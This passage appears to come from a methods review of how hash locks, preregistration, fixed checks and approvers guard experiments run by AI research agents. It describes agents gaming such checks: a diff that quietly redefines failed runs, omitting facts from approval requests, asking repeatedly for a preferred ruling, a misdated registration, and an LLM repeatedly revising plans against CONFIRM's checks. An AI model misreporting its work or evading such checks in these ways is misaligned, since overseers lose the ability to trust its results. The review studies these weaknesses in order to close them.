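Ding and Feng's program would not start the main run unless 167 file hashes and six prompt hashes matched the lock. It also checked the versions of the methods, the names of the models and providers, the hashed seeds and the software environment, which turned out to matter slightly. When they ran the same analysis on a different type of computer, one limit of a confidence interval moved by 0.46 euros per square metre, though no conclusion changed. An audit afterwards confirmed that the planned models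 and providers had answered all 21,134 calls with the planned settings.

Even this lock had gaps. It left out the preregistration documents, which Ding and Feng had uploaded before the run but whose hashes they recorded only afterwards. They locked the analysis code during the run, before the evaluator had computed any scores. By then the records could already contain profits from individual crops, so this order protects the analysis only if nobody used that information. An error in the code also forced Ding and Feng to repeat part of the study under a new lock some days later, and they can't rule out that a provider had changed a model in the meantime.

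In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) studied whether a second AI model can improve software tests written by a first. A program inserted small bugs into working code. The first model wrote tests, and the second, called the critic, saw which bugs the tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them. One hypothesis was that a critic from a different company would catch more bugs than one from the same company as the first model.

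The command that started each run stopped unless the protocol file matched, byte for byte, the latest version committed to the project's repository. Otterson also hashed the prompts, required that anyone be able to recompute every reported number from the logs of individual runs, and prohibited repeating a valid run to get a better result. The check on the protocol file ensures that every change leaves a record, but it doesn't prevent changes, because someone could edit the protocol, commit the new version and carry on. The first experiment went through ten numbered amendments and a change to a prompt.

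Under this lock, the first experiment still produced a false result. The different-company critic appeared to catch 217 bugs that the same-company critic missed, and to miss none that the same-company critic caught (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). The difference arose because the same-company critic wrote longer replies, which were limited to 16,000 tokens. The software cut off replies that exceeded the limit, rejected them as faulty and recorded that they had caught nothing. The automatic checks didn't detect the problem because nothing had crashed and no file had changed. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found it by examining why those replies kept failing.

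After Otterson corrected the software and repeated the affected runs, the different-company critic led by 5 bugs to 0, with a p-value of 0.0625. Part of the drop from the original 217 bugs occurred because Otterson never got a valid repeat for the program that had supplied 185 of them, so that program left the comparison. On the program that had supplied the other 32, the two critics now caught the same number.

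The lock could not have prevented this error because the faulty limit was in the software from the start. The simulated trial runs described earlier might have caught it if they had included very long replies. For a second experiment, Otterson published the protocol before writing the program that would run it. The software now reported cut-off replies, and it found three.

### What a timestamp proves

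Otterson's public upload gave the second protocol a date that others could see. Version control systems such as Git identify each version by a hash that also covers the previous version, so rewriting an old file changes every later identifier. But the date on a version comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. Many projects have only a private repository, where nobody else can confirm when a version existed.

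Tallam's study tested whether an AI agent returns to its earlier behaviour after someone restores its original description of itself. Tallam committed the decision rule to a private repository on 16 April 2026 and ran the experiment on 18 April. Tallam calls the preregistration self-asserted because no hash of the rule was public before the run. Tallam later deposited the files in the Zenodo archive and argues that this makes the order of events checkable. The deposit lets readers inspect the rule and the code, but it proves only that the files existed by the day of the deposit, so readers still have to trust Tallam that the rule preceded the run by two days.

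The written rule in that study also did not match the code. The rule required an effect in models from both companies, but the script accepted an effect in any one of four combinations of model and measure. All four passed, so both criteria gave the same verdict, and Tallam corrected the script 42 seconds after committing the verdict. Locking both files with hashes in advance would have preserved the mismatch.

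Other projects acknowledge the same weakness in their dates. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) locked every script in one of its studies, and the analysis stops if a file differs from its locked version. However, the time of the lock is recorded only in a private repository. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) also relies on its repository's history for its dates and calls this weaker than an external registration.

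*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the Claude-run programme, registered one analysis a day after its result. The project has since withdrawn the registration document, which incorrectly listed the registration as coming first. An earlier amendment had specified the method, but not three of the comparisons made with it. Amendments also came too late in two other studies. One was added at the same time as the rebuilt test items it was meant to govern, and the other came after two pilot readings it should have covered.

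An outside timestamp on that registration would have been genuine, but it would have shown only that the plan existed by a certain day, not whether the result already did. To show that the results are newer, a researcher can make the experiment depend on something nobody could know at registration, for instance by deriving the random seeds from a lottery draw the following week. The agent then can't have completed those exact runs before registering, but it could still have tried the experiment with other seeds and chosen its plan based on the results.

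A criterion can also be fixed before the final data but too late to count as a preregistration. In *How a Prediction Dies*, the agents settled their complete criterion 3.4 days before the data used to judge the prediction, but they had worked out several of its definitions after seeing earlier data. The paper therefore describes the criterion as locked but not as preregistered in the strong sense.

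### Do locks reduce false claims?

A lock should reduce false claims by preventing an agent from choosing among analyses after it sees the results. How much it helps in practice is unclear, because none of the studies described here compared the number of false claims from the same experiment run with and without a lock.

They do show that many errors get past a lock. In one study in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an AI auditor read the wrong program 384 times. Automatic checks had correctly confirmed that every condition contained the same program, but it was the wrong one. The agent discovered the mistake when it noticed that a program on a rating sheet gave the right answer when it was supposed to give a wrong one.

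Another study in the same programme measured this blind spot. The project built reports that cited a results file and a log for every number, then introduced errors into some of them. A fixed program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in both the report and its files. An AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports meant to be free of errors, and 8 of those flags identified real mistakes in how the project had built the reports. Like the fixed program, hashes can only show that things match.

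### CONFIRM: a locked plan with fixed checks

CONFIRM, the brain-imaging system that Wei and colleagues built to run plans written in fixed fields, also applies five checks to the result after the analysis. Each hashed and locked plan fixes, among other things, the replication datasets, the number of tests the agent intends to run and the threshold for passing each check.

| Check | A claim about a single brain measure passes if |
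|---|---|
| Search history | The effect is still significant after correcting for every test the agent ran |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for any recorded difference between the groups in site, scanner, magnetic field strength or software version |
| Power | The planned sample has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations |
| Stability | At least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses agree |
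| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset |

The first check addresses p-hacking directly. An agent might declare one test in its plan and run twenty. The software therefore counts tests in three ways and uses the largest number:

M = max(tests declared, tests in the agent's log, tests actually fitted)

The p-value must then be no larger than 0.05/M. With one declared test and twenty in the log, the threshold is 0.0025. The correction works only if the log is complete, so the software rejects a claim whose search history is unknown.

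The stability check is a small multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable version of an analysis and examining all the results. For a single brain measure, each version includes or omits head size, includes or omits the scanning site, treats outliers in one of three ways, and uses one of two statistical models. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions, and at least 15 must agree.

Researchers choose one of three standards before seeing the results. Screen requires only the checks on search history and confounds, Replicate adds replication, and Full requires all five checks.

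To test the system, Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, which contains 489 claims with locked plans and data. It includes 279 claims from ordinary research questions, 60 that test whether findings carry over to other datasets, and 150 controls, each built with a flaw that should lead a careful system to reject it. In 42 of the controls, the groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so differences between scanners could be mistaken for differences in the brain. Another 42 used the best result from many tests without correcting for the number of tests, and 42 had randomly shuffled diagnoses. The rest had too few participants (21) or an effect that failed to replicate (3).

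Wei and colleagues compared CONFIRM with four alternatives on these controls and on 46 research claims about single brain measures. Three AI models and human experts had judged that published studies supported 31 of the claims and did not support the other 15.

| Method | Designed controls accepted | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evidence rule (VERITAS) | 38% | 65% | 40% |
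| One AI judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three AI reviewers (NeuroClaw) | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM accepted up to 61% of the supported claims and at most 3% of the designed controls, while the alternatives accepted 23% to 38% of the controls. Almost all of CONFIRM's advantage on the controls came from its check for confounds. The alternatives accepted 79% to 100% of the 42 controls with mismatched sites, and CONFIRM accepted none. Judging from the percentages, three of the four alternatives accepted only one or two of the other 108 controls, fewer than the four or five that Screen accepted. When Wei and colleagues removed the confound check from the Full standard, the share of controls it accepted rose by 24 percentage points.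 Removing the stability check or the correction for multiple tests made no difference, because other checks rejected the same controls.

The controls also break the same rules that the checks enforce. A control with mismatched sites leaves the site out of its analysis, and the confound check looks for that omission. The low error rate therefore shows that the software applies its rules reliably, but it doesn't show how often a claim that passes is false. The checks would miss a confound that nobody recorded. However, the AI reviewers received evidence that the groups came from different sites and still accepted most of these controls, which is a good reason to leave such rules to fixed code.

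CONFIRM had no clear advantage on the ordinary research claims. Simply requiring p < 0.05 in every dataset accepted slightly more of the supported claims than the Full standard did. There were only 15 unsupported claims, and both of these rules accepted two of them (13%). Screen accepted six (40%), twice as many as the single AI judge.

Every method evaluated the same locked plans and results, so the improvement came from the checks, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of locking. The checks still depend on the lock, since an agent that could lower a threshold or drop a replication dataset after seeing the results could pass them easily. To measure the effect of locking, researchers would have to give identical agents the same data and let only half of them revise their plans after seeing the results.

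In one of two further tests of the whole system, CONFIRM ran 289 analyses on its own, confirming 74 claims under the Full standard and withholding 215. Wei and colleagues then retested most of these claims on participants they had set aside. Of the confirmed claims, 63% passed the replication check, compared with 15% of the withheld ones, so the verdicts separated stronger claims from weaker ones. Only 25% of the confirmed claims passed all five checks again, mostly because the new samples were too small to pass the power check.

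The other test is closer to p-hacking. A language model could propose up to ten revised plans for each designed control in each of ten rounds, using the software's reports of which checks had failed. It could add a missing variable or study a related outcome, but it could not change the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds. The correction for multiple tests also grew stricter with every attempt. The software ran 10,716 revised plans, and none passed. But the model was trying to repair the claims, and an agent deliberately looking for gaps in the rules might have more success.

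Strict checks also reject claims that may be true. Of the 51 literature-supported claims in a larger set, CONFIRM withheld 59% under the Full standard. Of those withheld, 87% had failed to replicate in the second dataset. Some of the published findings may be wrong, but a real effect can also fail to replicate when the second dataset is small or its participants differ.

### Checks that people still have to make

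Brain Researcher, another system for brain imaging, leaves more of the judgment to people. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher can begin with a commitment card, which fixes the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success and failure. The system seals the card with a hash. After the analysis, it produces a claim card, which records the conclusion, its scope and the checks it passed or failed.

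In one project, an agent tested whether people with schizophrenia differed from others more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. The agent counted every significant result as support, even when the difference was in the wrong direction, so nearly all the analyses seemed to support the hypothesis. The automatic review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and looking at the results. After the correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The hypothesis was specified in the collaborators' own protocol, not on a sealed card, but a hash would not have caught the error either.

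Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of effects. The revised review accepted none of the 16 invalid claims in a set of 60 test cases. With so few invalid claims, the true rate of wrongly accepted claims could still be as high as 19%. They also assembled the set after they had found the error.

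## What happens when the real data do not fit the code?

A lock stops an agent from changing the registered script, which is a problem when the script needs to change. Simulated data contain only what the simulator's author thought of, and real experiments go wrong in other ways.

| What happens | What a frozen script may do |
|---|---|
| Training runs crash | Drop them, even if crashes are more common in one group |
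| Values are missing for a new reason, such as a scoring program that timed out | Skip the question or mark it wrong, depending on a default |
| A statistical model doesn't converge, meaning the software can't settle on a best fit | Stop, or print a warning beside an unreliable estimate |
| The data violate an assumption, for example because two control variables are almost identical | Report unstable estimates for both |
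| A bug affects a case that the simulator never produced | Return a wrong number without a warning |

Sometimes the code runs, but the data are too unreliable to apply a preregistered rule. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated an experiment on whether the average of a person's two guesses is more accurate than either guess alone. Before collecting data, they registered a runnable analysis script and a plan for cleaning the data. The plan excluded anyone who switched away from the browser window, because they might have looked up the answers. A technical fault made the record of window switching unreliable for participants who made both guesses in one sitting, so Steegen and colleagues had to abandon the rule for that group. They noted that an experimenter had been watching the room. In the other group, whose members made their second guess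 online three weeks later, the rule removed 21 people.

### How often does shared code fail?

Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020) checked 62 registered reports in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, which Peikert and colleagues cited, and their results give some idea of how fragile analysis scripts are. They reproduced the main results of 21 of the 36 articles that shared both scripts and data. They were fairly lenient, counting a script as running even if they had to correct file locations or load missing packages first.

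Obels and colleagues could not reproduce the results of 15 articles that had data and code. Eight lacked some of the code, six had code that gave errors, and one had code so complicated that the checkers gave up after 40 minutes. Obels and colleagues suspected that some authors had changed their data or scripts during publication without checking that the two still worked together. The checkers also disagreed at first about what counted as success. For R scripts, two checkers gave the same verdict on reproducibility only 56% of the time, partly because the more experienced checkers could get more scripts to work.

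These articles date from 2014 to 2018, and their authors shared the scripts alongside finished papers, so most of the code had presumably already run on the real data. A preregistered script has never been run on the real data, so it could easily fail more often. But its author can package the software it needs and test it on simulated data, which would prevent many of the failures that Obels and colleagues found.

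Peikert and colleagues mistakenly cite Steegen's study as an example of preregistered code that failed. They write that Steegen's group discovered after publication that part of their code gave different test statistics from those they had reported. The footnote they cite from the 2014 paper is about the 2008 experiment that Steegen's group was repeating. The published t-statistic for that experiment was 2.12, but its data give 2.68.

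After publication, Steegen's group found an error in their minimum sample sizes. *Corrigendum* (2015) corrects them from 439 to 452 for one group and from 48 to 61 for the other. The final samples were 471 and 140, so the error did not affect the findings. The group had calculated the original sizes in a power analysis program, outside the registered script. A second author repeated nearly all of the registered analysis in different software and got identical results.

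### Branches written in advance

The safest way to handle unexpected data is to register a response in advance. A script can include if-else branches that choose the next step based on the data. Peikert and colleagues give the example of a script that switches to a more robust method if the data violate the assumptions of the planned test. Decisions that depend on someone looking at a graph can't be coded this way, so the researcher has to describe them in words.

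The filtering experiment needs a branch for crashes, because its script drops a pair of training runs if either one fails. The researcher could add these lines just before the script returns its verdict:

```
lost_f = number of seeds where the filtered run failed
lost_u = number of seeds where the unfiltered run failed

if |lost_f - lost_u| >= 3:
    verdict = "inconclusive: crashes differ between groups"
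```

In the earlier simulation, filtering had no effect but the weakest fifth of filtered runs crashed, and the script wrongly returned "corroborated" 18% of the time. If each filtered run has a one-in-five chance of being that weak, the branch reduces that error rate to about 4%, because most such studies lose at least three filtered runs. But if 5% of the runs in each group crash for reasons unrelated to filtering, about 7% of studies will meet the branch's condition by chance and end without a verdict.

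Each branch needs its own test on simulated data because, like any other untested code, it may contain bugs. Five independent yes-or-no branches create 32 possible paths through the script, so a researcher who tries to anticipate everything will produce a pipeline that is hard to read and test.

### Standing rules for unplanned cases

Suppose the agent discovers, after all 40 models have finished training, that 60 of the 900 questions in the general set appear word for word, with their answers, in the unfiltered training text. The filter removed the pages that contained them. The unfiltered models answer 90% of those 60 questions correctly and the filtered models answer 60%, presumably because the unfiltered models memorised some of the answers.

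No branch of the registered script covers this case, and the script runs normally. It reports an average gain from filtering of 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.0, so the verdict is "inconclusive". Without the 60 leaked questions, the gain is 1.7 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1, and the verdict becomes "corroborated". Most researchers would agree that leaked questions don't belong in a test, but the agent would be removing them after learning that their removal produces a positive finding.

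In *Standard Operating Procedures*, Lin and Green (2016) suggest that a research group write down its default practices once and apply them whenever a plan has not anticipated a problem. They present these defaults as a supplement to plans, which take a long time to write and may still give too little guidance when something unexpected happens.

The rules that Green's group at Columbia University uses are public, and other researchers may copy or adapt them. According to Coppock, Green and Lin, in *Green-Lab-SOP*, they apply only to decisions that the plan has not made explicit, and never override the plan. A lab that trains language models could adopt defaults such as these:

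- If a test question appears in any model's training text, remove it for every model.
- Treat a missing score as missing, never as a wrong answer.
- If a model that allows for grouping doesn't converge, average the scores within each group and run a t-test on the averages.

Under the rule about leaked questions, the agent would have to drop the 60 questions no matter which group benefited. The rule is also easier to trust than a reason the agent gives afterwards, because the lab wrote it without this experiment in mind.

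Standing rules written in prose can be as ambiguous as any prose plan. For example, the rule about leaked questions leaves unclear whether a paraphrase counts as a leak. A lab could reduce this problem by writing the rules as shared functions that every script calls. Green's group keeps revising its document and asks anyone who cites it to give the version and date. For an agent, the lock should include a hash of the version in force, because an agent that can edit the rules could add a convenient default after seeing the results.

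### Amendments and deviation logs

If neither a branch nor a standing rule covers the problem, the researcher has to amend the plan. Peikert and colleagues expect most code preregistrations to need some modification once real data arrive, and they consider a deviation a problem only if it is not disclosed. They recommend keeping a running log that explains each change and links to the version of the code that made it, then summarizing the changes in the paper. Willroth and Atherton (2024) suggest a table for reporting deviations.

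The entry for the leaked questions might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | 60 of 900 general questions appear in the training text of some models |
| Change | Remove those questions for all models |
| Known at the time | All scores, under both analyses |
| Registered result | 0.6 points (−0.8 to 2.0), inconclusive |
| Amended result | 1.7 points (0.3 to 3.1), corroborated |
| Approved by | Name, date and what the approver had seen |

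The third row matters most to a reader worried about p-hacking. Researchers can't deliberately favour a result with an amendment they make before anyone has seen the scores, even if the data already exist. The same amendment needs a much better justification if they make it afterwards.

A log is only as complete as the person or agent who writes it. With registered code, readers can check it by comparing the two versions of the script line by line. Programmers call such a comparison a diff. Here, lines marked with a minus come from the registered script and lines marked with a plus come from the script behind the paper:

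```
-  3  QUESTION_SETS = [general, science]
+  3  QUESTION_SETS = [general without LEAKED, science]

-  6      return run has no checkpoint at FINAL_STEP
+  6      return run has no checkpoint at FINAL_STEP
+             or accuracy(run) <= 25
```

The log contains an explanation for the change to line 3 but no mention of the change to line 6. If every question has four possible answers, a model would score 25% by guessing, so the new line 6 discards models that do no better than guessing. Whether a run counts as failed therefore depends on its result.

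A reader comparing a prose plan with the paper would probably miss a change in the definition of a failed run. Suppose the plan was to "compare accuracy, excluding failed runs" and the paper reports that "we removed leaked questions and failed runs, then compared accuracy". Both descriptions are accurate under either definition.

Steegen's group published both the script they registered and the one they used. They say the later version adds descriptive statistics, some effect sizes and confidence intervals, and the code for a figure. Anyone can check this by comparing the files.

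When an agent reorganises a whole script, the diff can contain hundreds of changed lines that don't affect the result, which makes it easy to hide one important change among them. A diff of the script also won't show a new version of a statistics package, which can alter the result. Running both scripts on the real data and reporting both results addresses the first problem, and running the registered script in its original software environment addresses the second.

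### Comparing registrations with papers by machine

Most registrations are still prose, and reviewers often don't check them. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at information on a trial registry in the previous two years. The paper's tool, also called RegCheck, uses a language model to make it easier to compare a paper with its registration.

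A RegCheck user chooses which items to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. RegCheck splits the registration and the paper into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to each item, with a keyword search as a backup. A language model then reads the selected passages and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. Each verdict links to word-for-word quotations, so the user can check it against the documents.

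Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registration excludes patients whose kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute, while the paper gives a cutoff of 45. The registered outcome is the average change in a measure of blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who fell below a target. RegCheck would flag both differences, as well as a sample of 212 patients instead of 300, but leave the user to decide whether each deviation matters.

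Anyone can already upload two documents to a chatbot and ask for the differences. Cummins and colleagues give six reasons against relying on that:

- Small changes in wording or settings can change the answer, so two reviewers may get different verdicts.
- Chat products hide many of their settings, and companies can change the model without notice.
- Companies may train on uploaded files, which is a problem for confidential manuscripts.
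- A model's answer about the hypotheses can influence its next answer about the statistics.
- One request combines several tasks, such as finding the relevant text and judging it, which makes it hard to tell where an error arose.
- Chatbots don't always supply quotations, and without them the user has to search both documents anyway.

A researcher could avoid several of these problems with a short program that sends the same prompt to the same model for each item. RegCheck takes that approach and adds quotations and a report that others can inspect. But it lets users choose the language model, so two reports on the same paper can still differ.

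Cummins and colleagues had not formally measured RegCheck's accuracy by July 2026. They say the tool was generally very accurate in their own testing, but warn users to verify everything. Accuracy is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the team plans to test whether RegCheck agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with one another. They are also developing a version that compares analysis code with a description of the planned analysis. A code preregistration would need such a tool, because a diff of the code can't show whether the paper describes it correctly.

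### A pipeline that broke its own embargo

An automated experiment from September 2026 met two surprises at once and handled one well and the other badly. The study, *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), trained sixty small AI systems to carry out chains of arithmetic operations. Each system, which Marincat calls a society, makes four linked calls to a small language model. The study tested whether societies learn better when each call can read only its own part of the instructions. Generative AI helped to write, run and monitor the pipeline.

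Marincat hashed 38 files and had an outside archive copy them before drawing any random seeds. Under the plan, nobody would run the final tests until all sixty societies had finished training. A separate program would then issue the verdict, and would do so only once.

After the tests, the program that collects the results stopped. A file of settings prepared before training gave 1,224 as the number of cases in one secondary test, but the evaluation had produced 2,448 for each society. The test covers 12 operations in 3 positions, with 17 starting values and 4 phrasings:

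12 × 3 × 17 × 4 = 2,448

The settings file used an outdated figure of 2 phrasings, which gives 1,224. Marincat traced the wrong number through the code and found that only consistency checks used it, so it had not affected the training or the scores.

GPT-5.6 Pro, acting as a referee in a separate conversation, approved a correction to two fields and required Marincat to preserve the original file, use a program to confirm that nothing else had changed, and publish the full sequence of events. The verdict program started 33 seconds after Marincat deposited the correction.

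The embargo also failed, though less visibly, because the pipeline tested each society as soon as its training ended. As a result, 59 of the 60 final evaluations existed before the last society had finished. Marincat had seen summaries of the results before making the correction and acknowledges that it was therefore not blind to the outcome.

This probably did little harm to the main finding. The frozen evaluation code determines the correct number whatever the scores are, and Marincat reports no change to the scientific plan. The restricted societies also won all twelve matched comparisons by at least 39 percentage points, when the plan required 20. A breach like this would be more worrying in a study with a borderline result.

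The mismatch in the settings came to light because a program checked for it and stopped. The embargo was a promise in the protocol, and the pipeline did the opposite. A few lines could have enforced it:

```
if number of finished societies < 60:
    stop("final tests are under embargo")
```

### Who may approve a change?

Some corrections need very little judgement. Anyone who reads Marincat's frozen evaluation code can work out that the number should be 2,448 without knowing any results. Who approves such a correction matters less, as long as others can repeat the derivation.

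The leaked questions are different because a reasonable person could keep them, drop them or replace them, and the choice determines the experiment's conclusion. An agent that has seen the scores should not make that decision alone, but it could send the problem to someone who hasn't. Besides the scores, the request has to leave out which models saw the leaked answers. An approver who knows that only the unfiltered models saw them can guess that dropping the questions will favour filtering. A neutral request would ask what to do about 60 test questions that appear in the training text of some models.

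The approver could be another AI system, which is quick and can start without knowing the results. But the agent writes the request and may leave out an inconvenient fact. The ruling in Marincat's study explicitly depended on the facts submitted to the referee. An agent could also ask several times and keep the answer it prefers, so the system should record every request, including refused ones. A second copy of the same model may also share the agent's mistakes. A human approver avoids that last problem, but the researcher who commissioned the experiment may have seen the results too, and may want a positive one. None of the studies described here compared different approvers, so there is no direct evidence about which works best.

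It helps to delay showing anyone the scores. The pipeline could first check that every file is complete and that the script runs, and report only error messages and counts. The agent could then repair most crashes and formatting problems before learning which group did better.

If everyone involved has already seen the results, the paper can report the registered and amended analyses side by side. An agent running computational experiments can often also register the amended script and train 20 new pairs of models with new seeds, so that the amendment is chosen before anyone sees the new scores. The new pairs would still use the same training text and test questions, so the result could still depend on a peculiarity of either.

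## Which choices are settled before the code is frozen?

By the time an agent hashes its script, it has already chosen a question, a benchmark, the training settings and sometimes a prompt and a judge. Any of these choices can bias the result toward one answer, even if the frozen script runs correctly. Registration can't remove this bias because it binds only later decisions, and training new pairs of models can't remove it either.

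### The question and the estimand

The question of whether filtering out low-quality text improves a language model has at least two estimands. One is the gain when both groups train with the same settings, and the other is the gain when each trains with settings suited to its own text.

The two estimands can give different answers. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a public dataset called DCLM and on a version with more of its duplicates removed, using two similar learning rates. (The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.) The original dataset gave the better model at the lower rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did at the slightly higher rate. Wang and colleagues argue for tuning the settings to each dataset, because developers do so before training a full-sized model.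 An agent that registers identical settings for both groups has chosen the first estimand, perhaps without noticing.

Writing code forces a choice of estimand but doesn't show which one is right. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) compares how often em-dashes appeared in congressional press releases before and after language models became common. Its registration did not specify whether to pool all the later years or average their yearly rates, a choice that a script would have required. Pooling gave a ratio of 1.55, close enough to the registered threshold for the choice to matter.

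### The benchmark

A researcher can make many different methods look best by choosing which datasets to test them on. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Studies in that field typically use three to six datasets. By picking from the 715 possible sets of four, a researcher could make any of 6 methods come first and any of 10 reach the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

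*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) contains a mock report on a worthless method that seems to beat its rival on all twenty datasets shown. Every number is real, and only the selection of datasets is misleading. An outsider can't tell whether a researcher picked the datasets before or after computing the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, that reports from commercial model developers justify their benchmarks mainly by popularity and give little information about whether the developers ran others.

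### An undertuned baseline

A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, and a researcher can make it easier to beat by tuning it badly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for optimisers, the algorithms that update a model during training. The usual baseline is AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Several papers that claimed a twofold speedup for a new optimiser had used that recipe. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast.

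In the filtering experiment, the models trained on unfiltered text are the baseline. Suppose the agent tries several learning rates in a pilot, but only on filtered text. It finds that 0.0006 works best and registers that rate for both groups. The table gives the average accuracies at two rates and the verdict the registered script would return, assuming the gain has a standard deviation of 3 points across the 20 pairs.

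| Learning rate | Filtered | Unfiltered | Gain and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 for both | 60.0% | 58.0% | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.4) | Corroborated |
| 0.0003 for both | 58.5% | 60.0% | −1.5 (−2.9 to −0.1) | Falsified |
| The better rate for each | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0 (−1.4 to 1.4) | Inconclusive |

The agent reports the first row, and its pipeline passes every check. The false-positive rate on simulated data is 5%, because the simulator generates accuracy scores without modeling the learning rate. The hashes match because nobody has changed a file. The configuration looks fair because both groups use identical settings. Training 20 new pairs would give roughly the same gain, and training 100 would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 2.6 points, making the misleading result look more certain.

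An agent can undertune a baseline by accident. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), explicit advice on tuning improved an agent's scores in 7 of 9 machine-learning competitions, so the agent had been tuning too little by default.

Tuning accounts for more of an agent's apparent progress on some tasks than on others. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent repeatedly edit a training script and keep each change that helps. On that task, conventional search methods found similarly good settings about four times faster than the agent, according to *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). When *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) adapted autoresearch to tables of data and allowed 50 trials, conventional search matched or beat it on three of four datasets.

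*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found the opposite on scientific problems, where an agent allowed only to tune settings did much worse than the same agent with the same computing budget and no such restriction. Ten of the paper's 20 baselines came already tuned from their original papers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), which adopted its baseline setup from Wen and colleagues, also reports a lasting 20–30% speedup over AdamW for one new optimiser. A gain over a baseline may therefore be genuine, but a reader needs to know how the researcher tuned both methods.

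### The prompts and the model tested

When a language model produces the data, its prompt is part of the measuring instrument. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied research that uses a model to label texts, for example by political position, and then uses the labels in a regression. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. They treated the conclusions drawn from human labels as correct.

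For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. By choosing among these combinations, a researcher could also hide 98.1% of the true effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. Even without searching through combinations, the conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested and for half with the smallest. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current error rates may be lower.

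The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error, and no style of prompt was reliably safer. But each rewording still gave the researcher another chance to get the result they wanted, and a registered script would record only the prompt that produced it.

The choice of model to experiment on can also determine the result. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the fastest optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion, so an agent that registers the smaller size will report a larger gain. Wang and colleagues compared 23 ways of preparing training text and found that the ranking from a small model trained at a standard learning rate was very different from the ranking from a larger, well-tuned model.

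### The model used as judge

Many experiments use a language model to decide which of two answers is better. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI systems and vote. Han and Kim used the verdicts to rank nine systems and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

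The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The two judges closest to the voters each disagreed with them on the order of 2 of the 36 possible pairs of systems, and the furthest, GPT-6 Luna, disagreed on 15. Voters had a clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairs that Han and Kim compared directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched 22 of those preferences, while Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 and matched only 7. The larger Claude models matched the voters less well than Haiku did. Han and Kim caution that a judge closer to the voters isn't necessarily more correct.

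Adding a second judge, a common safeguard, helped little here. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one where both differed from the voters. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 pairs. Without human votes, a researcher couldn't have known which judge was poor.

Judges may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that four families of open models favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. But the bias isn't universal, since Haiku rated systems from its own developer lower than Han and Kim's voters did. An agent that evaluates its own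 output with a copy of itself should measure this bias before registering the judge.

Han and Kim hashed their prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code in advance, but the set of judges still changed. They registered six judges and dropped one because it needed a hosting account, which they decided not to open after seeing results from three of the others. Their first hypothesis required a median τ above 0.8. With five judges, the median was 0.67, and the sixth could have raised it to 0.78 at most, so dropping that judge didn't change the result for this hypothesis, but it could have changed the results of two other tests.

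### Running the experiment before registering it

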